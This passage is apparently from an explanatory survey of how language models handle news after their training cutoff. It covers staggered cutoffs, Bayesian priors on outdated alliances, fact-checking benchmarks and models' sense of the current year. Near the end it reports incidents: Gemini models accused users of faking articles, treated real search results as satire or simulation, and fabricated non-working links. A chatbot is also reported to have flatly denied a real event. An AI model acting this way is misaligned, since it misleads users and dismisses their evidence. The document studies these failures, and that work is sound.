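| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

More than half of the 35 models had at least two breaks in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff is close to the last break and does not reflect its weaker knowledge of the nearly two years before that break.

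Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs correspond to different training stages. But eleven models from nine companies have their earlier break in the second half of February 2023, and it would be odd for nine companies to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A shared cause, such as a change in the available web text, seems more likely. Harder questions from that month on could also contribute, but Grok-4's scores stayed high until late 2024, so question difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

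Models differ in how often they decline to answer when they lack a fact. After its last break, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, while Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. The two had similar gaps in knowledge, but only Gemma, the smaller model, regularly made false statements as a result. Despite the instruction not to speculate, it answered most questions about events it could not have known about, and it averaged 0.14 points out of 2.

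High refusal rates make cutoffs harder to measure, because a model may refuse questions about a period that its training data covers. The grader may also score outdated answers too highly. Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025) and replies that he is still alive, the grader could give this a high score as a reasonable statement. That reply would present outdated information as current, as did ChatGPT's "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela".

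### Which relations models know best

Questions about heads of state are unusually easy for language models. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about facts that change over time. Average accuracy was about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organizations. They attribute the difference to how much information with dates attached is public. A model that reliably knows who governs France may therefore be much less reliable about who runs an international body. Many of the questions concerned past periods, so the low scores reflect weak recall of dates as well as old training data.

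The benchmark also included questions about dates in 2050, for which the right answer was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 2%. When a model names a president for 2050, either it has no expectation of change or that expectation doesn't affect its answer.

Models also answered less accurately when given text from the wrong period. Accuracy fell by an average of 48% across five models when a question about the past came with a passage about the current office-holder, and by 18% when a question about the present came with a passage about a former office-holder.

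### Predicting the next day's news

Forecasting questions come closer to measuring expectations. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used language models to write questions from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024. One question asked whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. Such a question tests a model's memory if the event happened before its training cutoff, but requires it to predict if the event happened later.

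Across eight models and 31,510 questions, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, a relative drop of 21.55%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a relative drop of 11.33%. Accuracy declined slowly before the models' training cutoffs and, for several models, faster afterwards. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it, but its true-or-false accuracy declined more slowly after the cutoff than before.

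Part of the reported drop in accuracy comes from refusals, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong answers, although a refusal does not show that a model expected the wrong outcome. Two Mistral models refused so often that they scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The yearly average for true-or-false accuracy fell by 18.5% between 2020 and 2024 across all eight models, and by about 14% without those two.

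Dai and colleagues then gave the models news articles from before each event. More recent articles helped, though accuracy still declined over the years. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none.

Finally, Dai and colleagues gave the models the article each question came from, so the models could read the answer instead of predicting it. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over time. The researchers conclude that outdated internal representations hinder models even when the article contains the answer. If this is right, a true report cannot fully make up for old training data.

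The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that missing facts matter. Lazaridou and colleagues found no such loss in their reading test, which compared an older model with a newer one on the same questions. Dai and colleagues compared questions from different years, which may not have been equally difficult. All their models' performance also began to decline faster around September 2021, whatever the models' cutoffs. They suggest that training collections contain too much text from before that date, which is plausible, but a change in the questions would produce the same pattern.

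### A war that began after the cutoff

None of these tests focuses on alliances or hostilities. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers both in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran. The models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, had training data that ended before the war.

The researchers picked 11 points in time between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check against events. For each question, they gave the model news published before that point and asked for an analysis and a probability. The pool of news grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the oldest were left out when the text became too long. At every point, the researchers also asked five broader questions, including whether the conflict would become a global war.

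The quoted answers accept the war as real and reason from each state's commitments. After two missiles flew toward British bases on Cyprus, one question was whether NATO was likely to become involved. Claude and GPT-5.4 both distinguished what individual members were doing from what the alliance had agreed to do. Claude noted that NATO decides by consensus and that the conditions for collective defence had not been met. Later, it identified Pakistan's defence pact with Saudi Arabia as a way the war could spread. In these answers, the models used relations that still held to reason about hostilities that had just changed.

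The models also did not assume that Iran would act as it had in the last war. The news they were given mentioned Iran's weak response to American strikes in June 2025, but Claude and Gemini argued that Iran's leaders now faced a different situation and would be less restrained.

The models had more trouble with political signals. The day before the strikes, all of them recognized the danger of war, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and judged that Washington might still prefer diplomacy. Claude judged this unlikely. Gemini also overestimated the chance of direct British involvement, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it, while Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the absence of British warships in the Gulf. The models did better on economic questions, such as how cancelled insurance could close a shipping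 route without a physical blockade.

As news arrived, the models' answers shifted from leaning toward rapid containment to describing a long regional war. No model predicted direct fighting between major nuclear powers.

The study therefore shows that models can reason sensibly about new hostilities when they have plenty of news articles marked with dates. It provides little evidence about how a model handles a single surprising sentence, like the one ChatGPT received in January. The models had instructions to base their answers on the supplied information, and they had hundreds of articles from several outlets that corroborated one another. Testing them with one article or none would have shown how much their good performance depended on that support.

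The analysis is mostly qualitative, and the models may have seen some news from after the dates they were asked about. One quoted answer for 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Either the quotation is in the wrong place or later news got into the articles. Such a leak would make the models look more perceptive than they were.

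### A model from 1930

The gaps in these studies are at most a few years. The gap is almost a century for Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

Researchers gave the model short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a New York Times feature and measured its surprise in bits per byte, which is similar to bits per character. Surprise was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, so events of the 2000s were not much more surprising to such an outdated model than events of the 1960s. The measure mixes all three losses, since a sentence about a satellite launch contains new words, new facts and an event that few people in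 1930 expected.

Old training data reduced Talkie's knowledge much more than its grasp of ordinary English, according to a comparison with a "modern twin". The twin has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training, but learned from modern web pages. (The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers the twin, so others can repeat the comparison.) The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans of old print and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

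Wrong expectations are easiest to see in Talkie's conversation. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, asked about 2026, described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days. Liners already crossed the Atlantic in about half that time in 1930, so the steamship prediction was out of date even at the model's cutoff, probably because much of its training text was far older. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem with old Wikipedia pages.

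Modern introductions and wrongly dated documents got past the filter on Talkie's training data, and Levine and colleagues found that the model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". One answer is slim evidence, but it suggests that a model can learn scattered facts about an event without those facts changing its predictions.

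Talkie's answer was plausible for 1930. It also described Europe as full of "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. The prediction of peace was based on how states had behaved since 1918, and it would have counted against a true report of war from September 1939.

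## Plausibility as a prior probability

Talkie's forecast of peace was a fair guess in 1930, but it would have been a poor reason to reject a news report of war in September 1939. Old expectations still deserve some weight, because a surprising report is more likely to be false than an expected one from the same source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight they deserve.

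### Bayes' rule with an old relation inside it

Let E be the event that a report describes, and let D be the evidence for it, such as the report itself. The *prior probability* P(E) is how probable the event is before anyone weighs that evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 0.8, for example, means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the rule is

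P(E|D) / P(not E|D) = [P(D|E) / P(D|not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)].

The first bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it didn't. If a news agency would run a story 80% of the time when it is true and 0.4% of the time when it is false, seeing the story multiplies the odds that it is true by 200.

The old belief enters through the prior. Let R be the statement that the old relation still holds. The event can happen while the relation is intact or after it has ended, so

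P(E) = P(E|R)P(R) + P(E|not R)P(not R).

The numbers in this example are invented. A model learned in training that two states are allies, and it now reads the agency's story that one has ordered the other's troops to leave. Allies very rarely do this, so P(E|R) = 0.001. Former allies do it fairly often, so P(E|not R) = 0.2.

If the model treats the alliance as certain, the prior is 0.001. The story raises the odds from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. The model should then conclude that the story is probably false. If the model allows a 10% chance that the alliance has ended, the prior is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209, and the same story raises the odds to about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%.

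| Chance that the alliance has ended | Probability of the event before the story | Probability after the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 81% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 93% |

The mistake is setting P(R) to 1. The low value of P(E|R) is correct, since allies seldom expel each other's troops. But a 2% chance that the alliance has ended is enough to make the story about as likely to be true as false, and the average alliance in Leeds and Savun's data had roughly a 15% chance of ending within eighteen months. The event is improbable beforehand in every row of the table, so a model can be right to believe a report that it correctly rates as surprising.

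Certainty about R also prevents a model from correcting its belief, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. A model that allowed a 10% chance that the alliance had ended should raise it to about 79% after reading the story. If the model was instead certain of the alliance, it would have to interpret even a confirmed expulsion as a dispute between allies, and it would assign the next report just as low a probability.

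Enough evidence can still establish that the event itself happened. A second, independent story of the same strength would raise even the certain model's probability for the event to 98%. This may partly explain why models reasoned sensibly about the 2026 war with Iran when given hundreds of articles. But ten outlets that copy one agency provide little more evidence than a single story.

Some true reports are improbable even after allowing for change. Leaders rarely lose office through capture by foreign troops, so a low prior for the raid on Caracas was reasonable. But it was unreasonable to state flatly that "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela", because there was a roughly one-in-four chance that an average leader would have left office by then.

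### Whether models have anything like a prior

The calculation assumes that a model has some quantity that works like P(E). The probability the model gives to a sentence describing the event is a poor measure of it, even though it is the obvious candidate.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. They counted how often *base models*, which have had no post-training, gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The models did well when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. They did badly when the possible event was odd and the impossible one used a word related to the topic. For example, they tended to give "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence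 ending in "explorer".

On pairs like that, every model assigned the impossible sentence the higher probability at least about half the time, in both English and Mandarin. Performance on these pairs never rose above chance during training in any of ten versions of a model called Pythia, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

The test was small (154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones) and covered only one kind of impossibility, a lifeless thing doing what only a living one can. The cause probably applies more widely, since a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are and whether they usually occur together, as well as on whether the event could happen. A headline that pairs two allies with the word "bombs" may get a low probability partly because the wording is unfamiliar.

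Models do contain a better signal than this. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, classed events as probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with "yesterday"). They took pairs of matched sentences from two of these classes, subtracted the model's hidden states for one sentence from those for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction inside the model, for example from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

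In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, even on pairs built to mislead. Sentences that fell between two kinds were also the ones people disagreed about. During training, models learned to separate probable events from improbable and impossible ones first, and only last to tell improbable from impossible, which is the distinction needed to judge a startling but true report.

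So models' plausibility judgments are graded, but that doesn't make them probabilities. The scenes in both studies aren't set at any particular time, and neither study tested whether a model's estimate for an event rises, as the formula requires, when the model is told that an alliance may have ended.

### Outdated beliefs and favoured states

Favouring one of the states involved could also lead a model to doubt a report. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested for such favouritism by having four models score two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the foreign power supporting the proposal changed.

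| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, treated the four backers almost alike until Chupilkin asked for a short justification with each score. Its average then fell to 61.5 for China and 47.8 for Russia, but only to about 75 for the United States and the European Union. In its justifications, DeepSeek tended to treat Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or hidden motives.

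A model with no outdated beliefs could produce the same scores. The scores also measure approval of a proposal, not belief that an event happened. Chupilkin adds that a backer's reputation can be a fair consideration, because it may affect whether a proposal works. The objection is that the models factored it in without being asked to and without showing how much it counted. The sizes of the gaps are rough because each combination of proposal and backer was run only ten times.

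An outdated belief and a preference can lead a model to the same judgement about news. A model might reject a report that Russia has made peace with a neighbour because the model's information is old or because it views Russia unfavourably. Current, dated evidence that the relation has changed should correct for an outdated belief but not for a preference. ChatGPT stopped denying the Caracas raid once it searched the web, so its denial looks like the result of an outdated belief rather than a defence of Washington.

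### True stories that look false

News gives a more direct test, because researchers can compare a model's judgment of how plausible a story is with what happened. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, collected 431 NBC News stories from early March 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They told each model the date and asked it to score each unseen story from 1 (implausible) to 10 (plausible).

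Without search results, the true stories averaged 7.8, so the models rated most real news as plausible. But some stories scored as low as 3.3. GPT-4o gave low scores to reports on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and on the White House's response to a Sesame Street character's post about inflation. When the model had related articles, the average rose to 9.3, and more than half the true stories got the maximum score.

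Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the stories with believable errors, then revise them over several rounds to fix what a detector had flagged. Without search results, GPT-4o could not tell the final fakes from the true stories (AUROC 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing). With Google results, its AUROC was 0.86. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little with search results and not at all without them. A fake written to seem ordinary can start with a higher prior than a strange true story, and only outside evidence can reverse that order.

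A model can also go wrong by treating an empty search result as evidence that a report is false. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-4o checks a video by examining its content and by searching the web for evidence. A small trained classifier then combines the two verdicts. In one failure, GPT-4o judged from the content that a real accident on a building site was fake, because it was "highly improbable" that a steel bar would impale someone in that way. Its web search found nothing, and it concluded that somebody had made the story up.

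Luo and colleagues describe this as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. They note that the accident may have happened in a region with little English-language reporting, that local outlets may have used different terms, and that the search's date limits may have excluded the relevant pages. By Bayes' rule, an empty search counts against a report only to the extent that the search would have found the story if it were true. If the search would probably have found nothing either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds that the report is true should hardly change.

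The published counts suggest this error was common. The web check called 95 of 238 true videos fake in a Chinese dataset, and 101 of 200 in a TikTok dataset. The trained classifier overruled many of these verdicts, and the whole system was right about 86% of the time. In another failure, the content check rejected a true video partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as a date that doesn't exist. This mistake about leap years shows that a model can call a true story impossible for reasons other than outdated beliefs.

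### Accuracy on either side of the cutoff

If outdated knowledge were the main problem, models should be less accurate at fact-checking claims made after their cutoff. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on the fact-checking website Snopes and the opposite on PolitiFact. They gave models 3,212 claims from Snopes and 9,244 from PolitiFact, covering about nine years. On Snopes, GPT-4o was almost perfect on old claims, probably because it had seen the answers in training, and noticeably worse on recent ones. Giving it Google results restored most of the lost accuracy.

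On PolitiFact, accuracy without search rose with the year of the claim, even after the cutoff. A much smaller language model with far less knowledge showed the same rise, so better knowledge can't be the explanation. The trend also persisted when the researchers removed the speaker and date or paraphrased the claims. In the examples they read, older false claims were exaggerations that took research to refute, while many recent ones were sensational and recognizable as false from their general character.

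A detector can therefore score well on the benchmark's new claims by learning that sensational political claims tend to be false. The same detector would wrongly label as false a true report that a president had been seized in a night raid.

In other studies, models rated too many claims as true rather than too few. In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023) had an early OpenAI model rate 22,337 statements that PolitiFact's journalists had already checked. The model rated 67% of them as more true than false, compared with 31% for the journalists. For statements made after the model's cutoff in June 2021, the share with top scores fell only from 58% to 53%, although the journalists put 72% of those statements in their two lowest categories. The later statements included many more social media posts, so they were harder to judge as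 well as newer.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) likewise found that models were better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones, and better with fixed facts than with changing ones. With search, the models were unable to assess fewer claims but gave more wrong verdicts, partly because some search results were irrelevant or poor.

These studies all tested models well behind the current ones, so the error rates are out of date. Their disagreement about whether models err toward belief or doubt is more informative. A model that lacks current knowledge judges a report by other cues, such as how odd the event seems, how sensational the claim is and whether a search returned anything. These cues can push it either way, so lacking current knowledge does not make a model sceptical in general.

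### The case for scepticism

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The following month, researchers asked several popular chatbots, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that all of them corrected the premise.

That question has the same form as Wired's question about Venezuela. One premise was true and the other was propaganda, but a chatbot cannot tell which is which from the wording, so it cannot safely assume either is true.

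The arithmetic also supports caution about bare assertions, even after the prior is corrected. A user's question is weak evidence, because anybody can type anything and people often repeat what they have heard. Suppose its likelihood ratio is 5 instead of the agency's 200. In the example of the expelled troops, a model that allows a 10% chance that the alliance has ended should then give the report a probability of only about 10%.

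Startling claims also often turn out to be false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* that more than three quarters of the claims in a large international database of fact-checks are false or misleading. Fact-checkers choose doubtful claims, so the false or misleading share of all surprising news must be lower. But people are also especially likely to ask a chatbot about doubtful claims.

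Tests in 2025 suggest that chatbots repeat more falsehoods when they become less cautious. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests chatbots with false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the test mixed neutral questions, questions that assumed the falsehood and prompts designed to get around safeguards. Inflection's chatbot had the highest rate, 57%, and Claude and Gemini had the lowest.

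The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, by which time the chatbots were searching the web for current events. False claims rose by 17 points over the same period. If every answer either repeated or corrected the falsehood, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

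The doubling is less certain than the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a false-claim rate of 20% for eleven chatbots, a month before the 35% figure. When the rate can change this much in a month, comparing two Augusts can't establish a trend.

By the summer of 2026, chatbots were doing better, at least on state propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and asked the six most used chatbots in the United States a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots, which had web access, corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. A search engine was counted as failing when all the relevant results on its first page repeated the false story.

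These audits are strong evidence that chatbots need to challenge premises, but they can't show how often they should do so, because every claim in the NPR test was false and NewsGuard's audits use false claims too. A program that replied "That didn't happen" to everything would do very well on them. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro challenged the premise at once, explained where the confusion might have come from and reached a firm conclusion, all of which NPR looked for in a good correction. But the event had happened, and a test made up entirely of false claims can't detect when a chatbot rejects a true one.

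### Doubt without denial

A chatbot can protect users from false claims without denying true ones. If a report has a 10% chance of being true, replying "That didn't happen" will be wrong one time in ten. The chatbot can instead say "I can't confirm this, and it would be surprising," which is accurate whether or not the report is true. Claude's first reply about the Caracas raid was cautious in this way.

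Unlike a careful statement of doubt, a refusal to discuss a false claim gives the user no warning about it. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

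A chatbot's warning can also come too late in a reply to help. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published it, but a network of pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. The reply didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have missed the warning.

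Models differ a great deal in how readily they withhold judgement. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LiveFact* with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. For each claim, they gave the model headlines, sources and dates from web pages available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The model had to answer "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous", and human reviewers decided which answer the evidence so far could justify. "Ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims three days before the event and 34% three days after.

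| Model | Correct with evidence from three days before | Correct with evidence from three days after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 69% |

Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly declared claims real or fake when it had almost no evidence. Llama 3.1 8B seemed more cautious, but it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived, so its early score is little indication of good judgement. Answering "Ambiguous" every time would have scored 84% on the early evidence, higher than any model scored. GPT-5.2 is a more convincing example of good judgement, because it held back early and then mostly reached the right verdict.

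LiveFact doesn't test outdated beliefs directly, because each claim came with background on the people and states involved, such as who the current US president is, so the models did not have to rely on their own knowledge. LiveFact does show that some models can withhold judgment until they have evidence when "Ambiguous" is an option, which a test that allows only "true" or "false" cannot show.

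Developers could also try to make a model doubt more selectively by teaching it how misinformation works, but this could make it doubt true reports as well. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, using 40 true claims and 240 false ones about events after the model's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o wrote the false claims. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing one of 50 survey respondents.

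Some runs began with a briefing on the persuasion strategies that recur in fact-checked falsehoods, such as borrowed authority, appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy. The full version added a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false. Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points above false ones on average. The full briefing widened the gap to 2.06 points, raising true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowering false ones from 3.25 to 2.63. Just prompting the model to think about accuracy made no difference.

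Gemini 2.5 Flash became more cynical when it learned the strategies without the reminder. On claims for which it reported no factual basis, its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its belief in false ones did not fall, so the gap between them shrank from 0.88 to 0.44. Adding the reminder, a single short instruction, widened the gap to 1.96.

The benefit for people was much smaller. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by 0.42 points. No briefing changed participants' belief in true claims.

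The results for the two models are encouraging, with some limits. A language model wrote all the false claims, so part of the gain may come from recognizing that model's habits, and human propagandists may be harder to catch. Both models are also old by now. The briefing covers persuasion techniques, which helps a model weigh the evidence in front of it but doesn't correct the prior, because it leaves out how much time has passed since the model's training and which alliances might have ended since then.

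## What date the model thinks it is, and reports it takes for fiction

To estimate how much may have changed since its training, a model needs today's date and a rough idea of when its training data ends. It gets the end date from training, but today's date usually comes from a line in the system prompt. If that line is missing, or the model gives it little weight, the model tends to answer as though its training data ended yesterday, so a report from a year later seems to come from the future. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and there they have attributed such reports to satire, a broken clock or a test.

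### Two current years in one model

A model's output reveals its current year in two ways, which van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured separately in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

The first method uses grammar. A model usually predicts "was" or "were" after the words "In 1960 there", and "will" or "is" after "In 2050 there". For each year, the researchers compared the total probability of the past forms with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the past forms are less probable is the model's *implied year*.

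The second, the *stated year*, comes from asking the model directly. It is the model's average answer to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year.

Across 13 base models, the year implied by the verbs was off by an average of 0.85 years from the year the model's training data ended. It was exactly right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. Cheng and colleagues' method, which matches a model to old versions of Wikipedia, missed by 2.71 years on average. Both methods tend to give too early a year, but the verb method is off by less. For RedPajama, it gave 2021, two years closer to the end of the training data than the Wikipedia method's estimate.

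The two notions appear at different stages of training. Van Adrichem and colleagues followed them through OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data from each stage. In the smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, the implied year was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining, on general web text. It moved to 2023 after the second stage, on a smaller and better selection, and stayed there through post-training. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the training text gave similar years, 2020 and 2024, so the model probably learns the implied year from ordinary sentences.

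The model did not give a consistent year until post-training. At the end of pretraining, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011 with a spread of 15 years, and it gave its most likely answer a probability of only about 6%. After *supervised fine-tuning*, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, it answered 2023 to every prompt.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model's answers to the ten prompts were still consistent, but the year it gave was 2021. Fine-tuning therefore makes the model's answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

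### Changing one year without the other

A developer who wants a model to treat 2026 as the present would normally put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. After fine-tuning with these system prompts, the model stated the target year 94.6% of the time. But its implied year matched the target for only six of the 351 years (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

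Other methods also failed to shift both the stated year and the implied year. Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the stated year every time, but the implied year matched the target in only one of eight cases. Editing the weights directly could move either year, but an edit aimed at one barely changed the other. The researchers suggest this is because the stated year had no consistent location in the hidden states. They could control the verb tense, however, by changing a single direction in the hidden states at the position of the year, much as a model retrieves a fact about a person at the position of the person's name.

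The headline figures overstate the problem for ordinary use, because few people need a chatbot to believe that it is 1904 or 2223. A deployed model needs a shift of a year or two, and when the prompt gave 2029, the implied year did move to 2029. Larger models also varied a lot. Among nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B both stated the target year every time, but the implied year matched it in 53% of cases for the 27B model and 1% for the 9B model.

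Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether a model with an old implied year is more likely to reject true news. Their result would explain why, in the incidents below, the reasoning repeats the prompt's date correctly and then treats it as the future. But verb tense is a narrow measure, and when the researchers tried to infer the year a model takes to be current from its factual knowledge instead, neither of two attempts gave a clear answer.

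A date in the prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Many open models come with software that inserts today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models questions on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and changed only this date. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Overall scores moved by only about two points because most of these changes cancelled out.

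Moving the date by one day changed the model's answers to 4.3% of the questions. One day is unlikely to alter a model's picture of the world, so much of this effect is probably noise from the small change in the text. Single conversations like the ones that follow should therefore be read with caution, since the model might have answered the same question differently if the date had been a day later.

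### Arguments about what year it is

Most of the evidence that models take true reports for fiction comes from individual users, and much of it concerns Google's Gemini. In March 2025, a user on Google's developer forum reported in *Time craziness from the past* that Gemini 2.5 kept giving the date as May 2024. The user gave it a link to a website showing the current date. Gemini replied that it could open the page and that the page also showed May 2024. It called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical".

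The following month, another user found a note in Gemini 2.5's reasoning that attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. According to *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model apologized when the user asked about this, but it went on to describe 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

The best-known case involved Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model refused to believe that it was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When Karpathy showed it articles and images, it accused him of making them with AI and pointed to supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries and image thumbnails were fake.

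Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, the model looked up the news and conceded. TechCrunch's account, which BusinessGhana republished, quotes the model as writing "My internal clock was wrong" and apologizing for "gaslighting" him. This was one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the prompt itself may have given the wrong date.

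Models sometimes took real reports for fiction even when they could search. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, the name the Trump administration had given the Department of Defense the previous September. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the search results as a sign of satire or an alternate reality, because they carried dates from 2026 and referred to JD Vance as vice president.

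When the same user asked about Vance hosting a talk show from the White House, Gemini treated the search results in its reasoning as almost certainly simulated, and the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of this. It then decided to answer as if the results were true. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of reasoning that treated the present as hypothetical. These are one person's examples, but they differ from Karpathy's because Gemini had both the right date and working search, and treated both as part of the fiction.

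Sometimes the answer was worse as well. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes how Gemini, in Google's programming tool Antigravity, offered to add references to a web page about a war. Gemini made up the links, so none of them worked, and it then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. The app may have run a search when Antigravity did not.

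### A newspaper that was supposedly wrong

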